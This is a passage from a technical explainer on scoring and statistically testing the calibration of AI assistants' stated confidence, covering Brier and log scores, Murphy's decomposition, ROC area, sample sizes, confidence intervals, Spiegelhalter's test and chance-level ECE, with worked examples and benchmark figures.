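Lower scores are better, and 0.255 is poor. An assistant that said "50%" every time would score exactly 0.25, whatever the outcomes. Saying "60%" every time would have scored 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.240, though we know 60% was the best constant only because we have seen the outcomes.

The Brier score is a proper score, which means that an honest report minimises the expected penalty. To see why, suppose that a claim has probability p of being true, given everything the assistant has to go on, and that the assistant states q. The expected penalty is

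p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The assistant's stated confidence, q, doesn't affect p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the assistant minimizes its expected penalty by stating p. For example, if p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating 90%.

Other scores that look equally reasonable don't have this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, the expected penalty would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. With p = 0.7, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for honestly stating 70% and only 0.30 for falsely claiming 100%. Training or rewarding an assistant by this score would teach it to exaggerate its confidence. ECE isn't proper either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push it towards zero by stating its overall accuracy for every answer,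 even if it has good reason to be more confident in some answers than in others.

### The logarithmic score and a failed claim at 99%

The logarithmic (log) score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln(q) for a true claim and −ln(1 − q) for a false one, where q is the stated confidence and ln is the natural logarithm. The expected penalty, −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is lowest when q = p. The twenty-claim record has a mean log score of 0.739, again worse than always saying 50% (0.693) or 60% (0.673).

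The two scores differ most when an assistant is almost certain and wrong:

| Confidence in a claim that proves false | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

If the assistant had stated 99% confidence in one of the three false claims it made at 90%, its Brier score would have risen about 3%, from 0.255 to 0.264, and its log score about 16%, from 0.739 to 0.854. If it had stated 100%, its log score would have been infinite and would have stayed infinite however many of its later claims were true.

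Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues compare forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had an infinite log score, but their Brier score of 0.184 was better than the 0.193 of Trinity College Dublin's forecasts. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin".

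The log score is better when the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters, as it would for drug doses. But an assistant that answers in whole percentages can easily round "almost certain" up to 100%. To compute a log score, a user may have to replace 100% with, say, 99.5%. If even one of those claims fails, the result can depend heavily on the replacement chosen. The Brier score is the safer default for most personal records.

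### What miscalibration costs a user

Proper scores also arise from ordinary decisions, such as whether to check a claim. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and the user loses 50 minutes to each missed error. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 10/50, or 20%. A user who takes the twenty confidences at face value will trust the 90% claims and check the 60% ones. The user loses 150 minutes to the three errors among the trusted claims and spends 100 minutes on the ten checks, for a total of 250 minutes. Checking everything would have taken 200 minutes, so the assistant's overconfidence wasted 50 minutes of this user's time.

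Another user loses only 20 minutes to each missed error, so checking a claim saves time only when confidence is below 50%. This user trusts all twenty claims and loses 8 × 20 = 160 minutes to errors. The miscalibration that harms the other user does not harm this one, because knowing the real hit rates of 70% and 50% would not have saved any time. Checking the 50% group would have taken as much time as its errors did.

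Each ratio of costs gives its own proper score. As Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues explain, the Brier score averages these scores, weighting all decision thresholds between 0 and 1 equally. The log score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where people act only if they are almost sure.

Perfect calibration protects all of these users. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that if a forecaster's calibration error shrinks to zero by the Brier measure, it also does so for every bounded proper score. The log score is unbounded, so this result doesn't cover it. In the example, the calibration error for the decision is the 50 minutes of avoidable lost time, and the average of such losses would shrink to zero in the long run. Comparisons of how informative two forecasters are can depend on the score. One perfectly calibrated forecaster can do at least as well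 as another on the Brier score but worse on a different proper score.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The twenty-claim record contains some information, since the 90% claims were true more often than the 60% ones, and yet a constant 60% beats it. A decomposition published by the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973 shows why:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The name "reliability" is confusing because it refers to calibration error, so lower is better. The three terms are:

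- reliability: the mean of (stated confidence − hit rate at that confidence)², here 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.025
- resolution: the mean of (hit rate at that confidence − base rate)², here 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.010
- uncertainty: base rate × (1 − base rate), here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240

The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.025 − 0.010 + 0.240 = 0.255. On the reliability diagram, reliability is the mean squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and resolution is their mean squared vertical distance to a horizontal line at the base rate.

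Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the decomposition more intuitively, by comparing three sets of confidences for the same claims. The stated confidences score 0.255. Replacing each with the hit rate at its level, so that 90% becomes 70% and 60% becomes 50%, gives 0.230. Replacing them all with the base rate of 60% gives 0.240. Correcting the stated confidences therefore improves the score by 0.025, which is the reliability term. Using a separate hit rate for each group instead of the base rate improves it by 0.010, which is the resolution. A record scores better than its base rate only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, and here it is smaller.

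Even sophisticated forecasts can score worse than the base rate. For rain forecasts in Niamey, Dimitriadis and colleagues used a version of the decomposition based on their own binning method. The forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a leading forecasting centre, scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 the base rate would have scored. Their resolution was 0.044, higher than that of a simple forecast based on past climate, but their calibration error was larger, at 0.066.

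The decomposition also separates the three assistants from the first section, Flat, Split and High. Each was right 70% of the time, so all three have an uncertainty of 0.21. Flat has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.21. Split has a resolution of 0.04, which lowers its score to 0.17. High's 25-point calibration error adds 0.0625, so it scores 0.2725.

### How the base rate affects the Brier score

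The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate. It peaks at 0.25 when half the claims are true and shrinks as the base rate approaches 0% or 100%. For an assistant's own answers, the base rate is its accuracy, so easier questions usually lower the Brier score even if the assistant is no better at judging its answers.

The altered record, with eight true claims at 60%, has a reliability term of 0.040, a resolution of 0.0025 and an uncertainty of 0.1875, which gives a Brier score of 0.225. This is better than the original record's 0.255, but the comparison is misleading because the altered record has worse calibration and less resolution, and its higher-confidence claims were true less often. Its score is better only because 75% of its claims were true, compared with 60% in the original.

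For this reason, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a study of reasoning models, treats the uncertainty term as comparable only within one model and one dataset. When two models answer the same forecasting questions, the questions are equally hard for both, so *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses the difference in their penalties on each shared question. ForecastBench, a public ranking of forecasters, has to compare models that answered different questions. It therefore adjusts the Brier score for difficulty, so that errors on hard questions are penalized less and successes on easy ones get less credit, as *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains.

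The base rate can also be too easy a benchmark. Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with the best simple alternative to avoid overestimating what they add. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example, which was right on 65% of law claims and 95% of arithmetic claims, had stated exactly those two numbers as its confidences. With equal numbers of claims on each topic, its resolution would be 0.15² = 0.0225. But a user who knew the two hit rates could have produced the same confidences by looking at the topic, so the assistant's confidences would not help the user decide which legal answers to check.

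The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if all claims in a group have the same stated confidence. Siegert shows that when a bin pools different confidences, such as 81%, 85% and 89%, the formula decomposes the score of the bin averages instead of the score of the original confidences. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, this mismatch was 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidences in ten equal bins. That is small relative to a Brier score of 0.255, but it is 30% to 60% of a resolution of 0.010.

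### The area under the ROC curve

We can also measure whether confidence separates true claims from false ones by looking only at the order of the confidences. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. We draw one true claim and one false claim at random and bet that the true one has the higher confidence. The area is the share of such bets we would win, counting a tie as half a win.

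The record has 12 true claims and 8 false ones, which makes 96 pairs. The true claim has higher confidence in 7 × 5 = 35 pairs, lower confidence in 5 × 3 = 15, and the same confidence in the other 46. Counting each tie as half, the area under the ROC curve is (35 + 23) / 96 = 0.60. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an area of 1 means every true claim had higher confidence than every false one.

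The curve shows what happens as the user lowers the confidence needed to accept a claim. A user who accepts only the 90% claims gets 7 of the 12 true claims (58%) and 3 of the 8 false ones (38%). Accepting every claim raises both rates to 100%. The curve joins these two points to the origin, where the user accepts nothing, and the area beneath it is again 0.60.

The area stays the same when the stated confidences change but their order does not, so it does not measure calibration. If the assistant had said 99% instead of 90% and 98% instead of 60%, the area would still be 0.60, though its stated confidences would have been far too high.

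However, the ROC area depends on the direction of the ranking, which Murphy's resolution term does not. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a classifier whose predictions are always the opposite of the truth has the maximum possible resolution. An assistant that stated 0% for every true claim and 100% for every false one would separate the two groups perfectly but rank them backwards. Its resolution would equal the uncertainty term, its reliability term would be 1, and its ROC area would be zero.

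The measures for the original record and some variations on it show how far they can disagree:

| Record | Gap | ECE | Brier | Log | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 points | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.739 | 0.60 |
| Same claims, restated as 70% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.652 | 0.60 |
| Same claims, all stated at 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.50 |
| Altered, with eight true claims at 60% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.678 | 0.43 |

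The altered record has the best Brier score and the worst ECE and ROC area. The gap can't distinguish it from the two calibrated records. ECE can't distinguish the calibrated record that separates two groups of claims from the one that doesn't.

The same disagreements occur with real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared two sources of confidence on 842 questions answered by small Qwen models. One was the model's choice among five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", converted to probabilities. The other was the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. With ten bins, the labels had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068. But agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032, and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The models answered 28% of the questions correctly, and the probabilities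 from the labels mostly stayed near that base rate, which kept their ECE low.

Training can also improve one measure while worsening another. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-8B, to state better-calibrated confidence in its answers to mathematics questions. On general reasoning questions, which were not part of the training, its ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but its ROC area also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. Its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy on average but separated right answers from wrong ones less well, a decline that ECE alone would not have shown.

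### Calibration without knowledge

An assistant that always states its base rate, as Flat does, is calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a degenerate case, in which the ECE is zero and the ROC area is 0.5.

A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing the base rate in advance. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the sequence of events. Nature can defeat any fixed forecasting rule. For example, if it rains whenever the rule gives a chance below 50% and stays dry otherwise, every forecast is off by at least 50 points. But the paper proves that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed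 frequencies in the long run, whatever the sequence. This requires only the past forecasts and outcomes, so the forecaster doesn't need to understand weather.

The theorem requires the forecaster to learn the outcomes as it goes along, which an assistant in ordinary use rarely does. But a user with a log can do something similar by replacing each stated confidence with its hit rate so far. After the twenty claims above, the user would read the assistant's next "90%" as 70% and its next "60%" as 50%. Foster and Hart (2023) prove in *Calibeating* that over a long record this correction lowers the Brier score by about as much as the calibration error had added, even if the hit rates keep changing.

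Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. In Dawid's example of alternating wet and dry days, a forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. Another, who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one, is badly calibrated, with an error of 25 points every day, but gets a better score of 0.0625 because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly. Changing those forecasts to 100% and 0% would bring the score to zero. The first forecaster has no calibration error to correct, and could improve only with information about which days will be wet.

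## How many outcomes does it take to tell good calibration from bad?

Suppose a user has checked ten claims that an assistant made at 80% confidence. If the assistant is calibrated and the outcomes are independent, the number of true claims follows the binomial distribution. The probability of k true claims is the number of ways to pick k claims out of ten, multiplied by 0.8^k × 0.2^(10 − k). If the assistant is overconfident and only 60% of such claims are true in the long run, 0.6 and 0.4 replace 0.8 and 0.2 in the formula.

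| True claims out of 10 | Calibrated (80%) | Overconfident (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 3% | 37% |
| 6 | 9% | 25% |
| 7 | 20% | 21% |
| 8 | 30% | 12% |
| 9 | 27% | 4% |
| 10 | 11% | 1% |

Two assistants each make ten independent claims with 80% confidence. The calibrated one is right 80% of the time on average, and the overconfident one 60%. The calibrated assistant has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer claims right and an 11% chance of getting all ten right. The overconfident one has a 17% chance of getting eight or more right. Eight correct claims would match the stated confidence, but that result is only 2.5 times as likely from the calibrated assistant as from the overconfident one. Seven correct claims are about equally likely from either.

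A stricter rule is to call an assistant overconfident only if five or fewer of its claims are true. A user who follows it will wrongly accuse a calibrated assistant 3% of the time, but will catch the overconfident one only 37% of the time.

A hundred claims are usually enough to tell these two assistants apart. *Calibration and Sharpness*, a chapter of an online statistics text, uses the example of 100 days with an 80% chance of rain, where the number of rainy days has a binomial distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. A calibrated forecaster will see between 72 and 88 rainy days about 97% of the time. If rain follows only 60% of a forecaster's 80% predictions, the chance of seeing at least 72 rainy days is less than 1%.

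The chapter assumes that days are independent, though it notes that real weather is correlated from place to place and hour to hour. An assistant's answers can be correlated too. Dey, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) that several answers to one prompt often share the same mistakes, so their test of confidence scores treats prompts, not answers, as the units of the sample. Asking an assistant ten times what year the Suez Canal opened does not give ten independent outcomes. The sample sizes below assume independence, so correlated claims would require larger samples.

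### A range for the true hit rate

A confidence interval shows how much a hit rate could differ from its long-run value. A 95% interval comes from a method that should capture the true value in 95% of samples. The usual method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent outcomes follows a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. With h for the observed hit rate and n for the number of claims, the interval is

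h ± 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

For eight true claims out of ten, this formula gives an interval of 55% to 105%, which includes impossible values. For ten out of ten, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that ten outcomes can prove the assistant never errs.

The trouble is that the formula calculates the spread from the observed hit rate, which may be far from the true one. The Wilson interval avoids this by testing every possible true hit rate in turn. It keeps each value for which the observed hit rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations, using the standard deviation that this value would produce. If the true hit rate were 49%, for example, the standard deviation over ten claims would be √(0.49 × 0.51/10), or 15.8 points, and an observed 80% would be 1.96 standard deviations away. So 49% is the lower end of the interval. The upper end is 94%.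 With z = 1.96, both ends come from one formula:

(h + z²/2n ± z√(h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each true hit rate is before any data. A common prior treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After eight true claims and two false ones, the plausibility of each hit rate p is proportional to p^8 × (1 − p)^2, a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 3. Its mean is 9/12, or 75%, which is the hit rate the user would have observed with one more true claim and one more false one. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 48% to 94%.

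| Record | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 48% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% |

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals nearly agree here, but only the Bayesian calculation gives probabilities for the true hit rate itself. For instance, after eight hits out of ten, there is a 31% probability that the true hit rate is below 70%, given the prior.

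Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 tests of each size: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The normal-approximation intervals fell well short of their nominal coverage on small tests, and even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed outcomes, also did badly. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage at all four sizes.

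Much of the failure comes from tests on which the answers are all right or all wrong. The normal approximation then gives an interval of zero width, which misses the true value. When true accuracies are spread evenly, every total from 0 to 10 is equally likely on a ten-question test, so this happens in 2 of 11 cases and coverage can't exceed 9/11, or 82%. With 100 questions, the two extreme totals account for about 2 of the 2.5 percentage points of missing coverage.

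Perfect scores are common in records of high-confidence claims. A calibrated assistant that makes ten claims at 95% confidence gets them all right about 60% of the time, so the usual formula would fail on most such records.

Bowyer and colleagues do not name a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe, because the threshold depends on the case. They recommend using the Wilson or Bayesian interval instead, since both are about as easy to compute and do no worse on large samples. The "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval has guaranteed coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

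### How many claims reveal a given gap?

The number of claims a user needs depends on how large a gap between stated confidence and accuracy they want to detect, and on how often they are willing to be wrong. The conventional choices are 5% significance and 80% power. Such a test wrongly flags a calibrated assistant as miscalibrated 5% of the time and detects a gap of the chosen size 80% of the time.

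Suppose an assistant states 80% confidence in each of n claims, but its true hit rate is 60%. If it were calibrated, its observed hit rate would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/n) = 0.4/√n. A test at 5% significance therefore rejects calibration when the observed hit rate differs from 80% by more than 1.96 × 0.4/√n = 0.784/√n.

The overconfident assistant's hit rate varies around 60% with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/n) = 0.49/√n. For it to fall below the rejection threshold 80% of the time, the threshold has to be 0.84 of these standard deviations above 60%, or 0.412/√n. The two distances together must fit into the gap of 0.2:

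0.784/√n + 0.412/√n = 0.2, so √n = 5.98 and n = 36

The same calculation for smaller gaps gives:

| True hit rate of "80%" claims | Gap | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 36 |
| 70% | 10 points | 137 |
| 75% | 5 points | 528 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of claims needed. These figures use the normal approximation, and an exact binomial test would need a few more than 36 claims for the largest gap.

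These counts also cover only claims at one level of confidence. If a fifth of an assistant's claims are at 80%, a user needs about 685 claims in total to collect 137 at that level. Assistants tend to reuse a few confidence levels, so claims accumulate faster at those levels and almost none fall at the others.

The number of claims needed also depends on the confidence level. Detecting a ten-point gap takes 194 claims at 50% confidence, 137 at 80% and 53 at 95%, because outcomes vary less when most claims are true. GPT-5.2 had a gap of this size at 95% in Dai and Wang's tests. The figure of 53 is rough, since a calibrated assistant would make only two or three errors in that many claims, and an exact test would need somewhat more claims. A user could still log enough claims to detect that gap.

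A test that finds no miscalibration is weak evidence of good calibration if the record is short. With 36 claims at 80%, an assistant whose true hit rate is 70% passes the test about two times in three. An interval for the hit rate shows this problem, because it still includes 70% in most of the cases where the assistant passes.

No real system is perfectly calibrated, so with enough outcomes almost any of them will fail a test of perfect calibration. In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) developed a calibration test and applied it to three image classifiers, each as trained and after five kinds of statistical correction, using up to 10,000 pictures. The test rejected perfect calibration in 16 of the 18 cases, though the measured calibration errors were all below 2.5 percentage points. Users benefit more from knowing whether the error is large enough to matter, and the paper also gives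 a version of the test that tolerates small errors.

### Testing a record with several confidence levels

Few users will collect 137 claims at each confidence level. A test that pools all the levels makes better use of the record, but its result depends on how it weights each level. The twenty-claim record from the previous section, with 7 of 10 claims true at 90% and 5 of 10 at 60%, shows how much the weighting matters.

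The simplest test compares the total number of true claims with the number that the stated confidences predict. Here the prediction is 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.6 = 15, and the actual number is 12. If the assistant is calibrated, each claim at confidence p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the total has a variance of 10 × 0.09 + 10 × 0.24 = 3.3. The shortfall in standard deviations is

z = (12 − 15)/√3.3 = −1.65

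A two-sided test at 5% significance rejects calibration only if z is beyond ±1.96, so this record passes. The exact probability that a calibrated assistant gets 12 or fewer right is 8.7%.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter (1986), in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*, proposed a test based on the Brier score. A calibrated claim at confidence p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), so the twenty claims should have a total penalty of about 3.3. The actual total was 5.1. To judge the excess of 1.8, we need to know how much the penalty varies by chance. The penalties for a true claim and a false one, (1 − p)² and p², differ by 1 − 2p, which makes the variance (1 − 2p)² × p(1 − p). The total variance is 10 × 0.64 × 0.09 + 10 × 0.04 × 0.24 = 0.672, and

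z = (5.1 − 3.3)/√0.672 = 2.20

By this test, the same record fails at 5% significance.

The tests give different results because they weight errors differently. The total counts every missing true claim equally. Spiegelhalter's test weights each claim by |1 − 2p|, so an error at 90% counts four times as much as one at 60%, and claims at 50% don't count at all. Two of the three missing true claims were at 90%, where a calibrated assistant would rarely fall so far short. The total partly hides this shortfall because the number of true claims at 60% varies a lot by chance.

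A z of 2.20 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The normal approximation gives a one-sided probability of 0.014, but adding the binomial probabilities of all records that score at least this badly gives 0.034. The result depends mainly on the number of errors among the ten 90% claims. A calibrated assistant would make one on average, but could occasionally make three or four and never fewer than zero, so the distribution is too lopsided for a normal curve to fit well.

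The approximation works on longer records. The documentation of calzone, a Python package for measuring calibration, reports a simulation of 10,000 perfectly calibrated datasets with 1,000 outcomes each. As calzone's *Spiegelhalter’s Z-test* shows, the test rejected 4.9% of them at the 5% level, almost exactly as it should. (The last formula on that page omits the square root in the denominator, which would turn 2.20 into 2.68.)

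*Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* (Pawel and Held, 2020) applies the test to much smaller sets, of 18 to 73 studies, to assess forecasts of whether repeated experiments would confirm the original findings. With sets this small, a user can replace the normal approximation with a simulation that draws each outcome at random with its stated probability, computes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of simulated scores at least as bad as the real one estimates the exact probability of getting such a score if the forecasts are calibrated.

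Each test can miss a kind of miscalibration. On the altered record from the previous section, with eight true claims at 60%, the opposite errors cancel and the first test gives z = 0, while Spiegelhalter's gives 1.46. Calzone lists a shift in the overall frequency of outcomes as a weakness of Spiegelhalter's test. Suppose one of ten forecasts at 30% comes true, and five of ten at 70%. Both groups are 20 points below their stated probabilities, but the penalty is lower than expected in the 30% group and higher by the same amount in the 70% group, so Spiegelhalter's test gives z = 0. The first test compares the total of 6 with the expected 10 and gives z = −1.95. This weakness matters more for forecasts of events than for an assistant's confidence in its own answers, which is seldom below 50%.

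A user should choose the test before looking at the outcomes. Someone who runs both tests and reports the smaller probability, or who tests again after every few claims, will wrongly reject calibrated assistants more than 5% of the time. For the twenty-claim record, 8.7% and 3.4% are both reasons to suspect overconfidence and keep logging.

### Claims at 99%

High confidences are hard to confirm because the evidence consists mostly of errors that did not happen. Suppose an assistant makes n claims at 99% and all of them turn out true. If its true error rate were e, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − e)^n. To find the largest error rate that is still plausible, we set this probability to 5%:

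(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. A user who checks ten claims and finds no errors can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is at most 26% (the approximation gives 30% because it is less accurate for small n). With a hundred error-free claims, the upper limit falls to 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

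An assistant that is right 99% of the time will still usually make at least one error in 300 claims. It makes three on average, and its chance of making none is 0.99^300, or about 5%. After one error, the user needs about 470 claims in total to conclude with 95% confidence that the assistant is right at least 99% of the time, and after two, about 630. An assistant is likely to meet this standard quickly only if its accuracy is clearly above 99%.

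Refuting a claim of 99% confidence can take far fewer outcomes than confirming it. If two of the first ten claims made at 99% are false, that is strong evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated assistant would make two or more errors in ten such claims only 0.4% of the time. A short log can therefore be enough to detect an assistant that says "99%" far too readily, but it is not enough to confirm that an assistant's 99% is justified.

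### Does calibration get harder to check as assistants improve?

Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that a model's calibration becomes harder to verify as its errors become rarer. Part of this result follows from the arithmetic above, and part depends on stronger assumptions.

Suppose a user wants to know whether an assistant makes twice as many errors as its stated confidence implies. The sample-size formula from the 80% example gives 86 claims if the stated error rate is 10% (a confidence of 90%), about 980 if it is 1%, and about 9,900 if it is 0.1%. The number of claims needed is roughly inversely proportional to the stated error rate.

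Wang derives the same growth and describes a threshold at about one expected error. With far fewer than 1/e outcomes, where e is the error rate, no method can reliably detect a gap as large as e. A sample that small will often contain no errors whether the rate is e or 2e. But the threshold applies only to gaps of that size. A few dozen claims are enough to detect miscalibration in an assistant that says 99% and is right 80% of the time.

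A gap of fixed size is easier to detect when errors are rarer, which is why a ten-point gap took 137 claims to detect at 80% and only 53 at 95%. Likewise, by the paper's formula, estimating calibration error to within one percentage point takes 200,000 outcomes for a model that is wrong 20% of the time and 10,000 for one that is wrong 1% of the time. The claim that "better models are harder to audit" is true only if we demand more precision from better models, which is reasonable only where even rare errors do serious harm.

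The paper's main theorem concerns a harder task, which is to estimate the expected calibration error over a continuous range of confidences. It says that the error of the best possible method, in the worst case, shrinks only as

(L × e/m)^(1/3)

where m is the number of checked outcomes and L limits how fast the calibration gap can change as confidence changes. With L = 1, the gap can change by at most one point for each point of confidence. The cube root makes progress slow, as halving the error takes eight times as many outcomes. If we want an estimate as precise as the error rate itself, the number of outcomes grows as 1/e² instead of 1/e:

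| Error rate | Claims to detect a doubled error rate at one confidence level | Outcomes to estimate ECE to within the error rate (Wang's formula, L = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86 | 100 |
| 1% | about 980 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | about 9,900 | 1,000,000 |

The paper's introduction gives the growth as 1/e² but cites a theorem that implies 1/e. The two rates apply to different tasks, and simple arithmetic confirms only the slower one, 1/e.

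The figures in the last column are approximate, because the theorem establishes how the error shrinks only up to unknown constant factors, which the formula sets to 1. Wang uses the formula to calculate a "verification floor" for each of 11 benchmarks and concludes that typical improvements on seven of them are too small to verify. A different constant would change that count. L is also uncertain, because it has to be estimated from the same noisy data. For Qwen3-Next-80B on a benchmark of 14,042 questions, L is 2.45 in one of the paper's tables and 5 in another, where 5 is the highest value the estimation method allows.

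Another of the paper's theorems states that no method can measure calibration without true outcomes. The proof compares two worlds in which an assistant gives the same answers with the same confidences, but the answers are less often true in one of them. Any method that uses only the assistant's output must give the same result in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one. Wang applies this to a second model acting as judge, but that step is correct only in the worst case, where the judge's marks are unrelated to the truth. A judge that marks many answers correctly supplies approximate outcomes, as GPT-4o did when Xia and colleagues compared its marks with people's.

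Without the smoothness assumption, a calibration gap could change sign between nearby confidences and go undetected. An assistant might be overconfident at 81.3%, underconfident at 81.4%, and so on along the whole scale, so that the errors cancel in any bin wide enough to contain several claims. Lee, Huang and colleagues prove that when confidences vary continuously, no finite sample can reliably detect miscalibration unless the gap changes smoothly enough. The slow cube-root rate also comes from gaps that change sign many times. Wang shows that if the gap follows a curve with only a few unknown parameters, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of outcomes, as it does for an ordinary hit rate.

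This worst case describes stated confidence poorly. Wang's experiments used confidences computed from token probabilities, which can take any value. An assistant asked for a number mostly reuses the same few, as Dai and Wang found. A user can therefore calculate a separate hit rate for each number the assistant often uses, and the binomial sample sizes apply without any assumption about smoothness.

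## Why can a well-calibrated assistant get a bad calibration score on a small sample?

Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant makes ten claims at 90% confidence and ten at 60%. By chance, eight of the first group turn out true, one fewer than expected, and seven of the second, one more than expected. The overconfidence gap is zero, because the mean confidence and the hit rate are both 75%. But the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10, which looks like an average error of ten points.

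ECE uses the absolute gap between the hit rate and the mean confidence in each bin, so a hit rate that is too high in one bin can't cancel one that is too low in another. A calibrated assistant gets an ECE of zero only if the two match exactly in every bin. This rarely happens, so its measured ECE is almost always too high. The chance-level ECE is the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated assistant would get from sampling noise alone.

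### Calculating the chance level

Take a single bin with n claims, all at confidence p. If the assistant is calibrated, the hit rate varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and its distribution is roughly normal. A normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean, so

expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For ten claims stated at 80% confidence, this approximation gives a gap of 10.1 points. The exact binomial calculation gives 9.7, so the approximation is fairly accurate even for such a small bin.

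The chance-level ECE is the average of these expected gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each bin. Suppose the stated confidences are spread evenly from 0% to 100% over ten bins, centred on 5%, 15%, ..., 95%. The average of √(p(1 − p)) over the ten bin centres is 0.40. With 100 claims, each bin holds ten, and the chance-level ECE is 0.8 × 0.40/√10, or about 0.10. The result is almost the same if the ten bins cover only 50% to 100%, where most assistants' confidence in their own answers lies.

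| Claims | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

For comparison, a calibrated assistant's overconfidence gap on 100 such claims would typically be only about 3 points in either direction, because the errors in the ten bins mostly cancel.

The chance level also depends on which confidences the assistant uses. If it makes 300 claims, 100 each at 80%, 90% and 95%, and each confidence level has its own bin, the chance-level ECE is only 0.024. So two calibrated assistants that answer the same number of questions can have quite different expected scores.

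A user can find the chance level for any record by simulating records as described in the previous section and calculating the ECE of each one. The average of these ECEs is the chance level, and their spread shows how high a calibrated assistant might score by bad luck.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) ran a million such simulations of a perfectly calibrated image classifier. Each used 200 pictures and 15 bins, with confidences that followed the pattern of a real classifier. The measured ECE was consistently well above the true value of zero. In further simulations, the upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and shrank as real miscalibration grew.

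### Claude's score on KalshiBench

Nel reports an ECE of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 on the 300 KalshiBench questions, using ten bins. Claude mostly gave the probability of "yes", as the prompt asked, so the confusion over what the number meant affects this score less. Applying the formula above to each bin's mean confidence and number of forecasts gives a chance-level ECE of 0.058. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same confidences would therefore have had nearly half Claude's ECE.

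Claude's score of 0.120 is still too high to be due to chance. With these bins, a calibrated forecaster's ECE would have a standard deviation of about 0.015, so Claude's score is more than four standard deviations above the level expected by chance.

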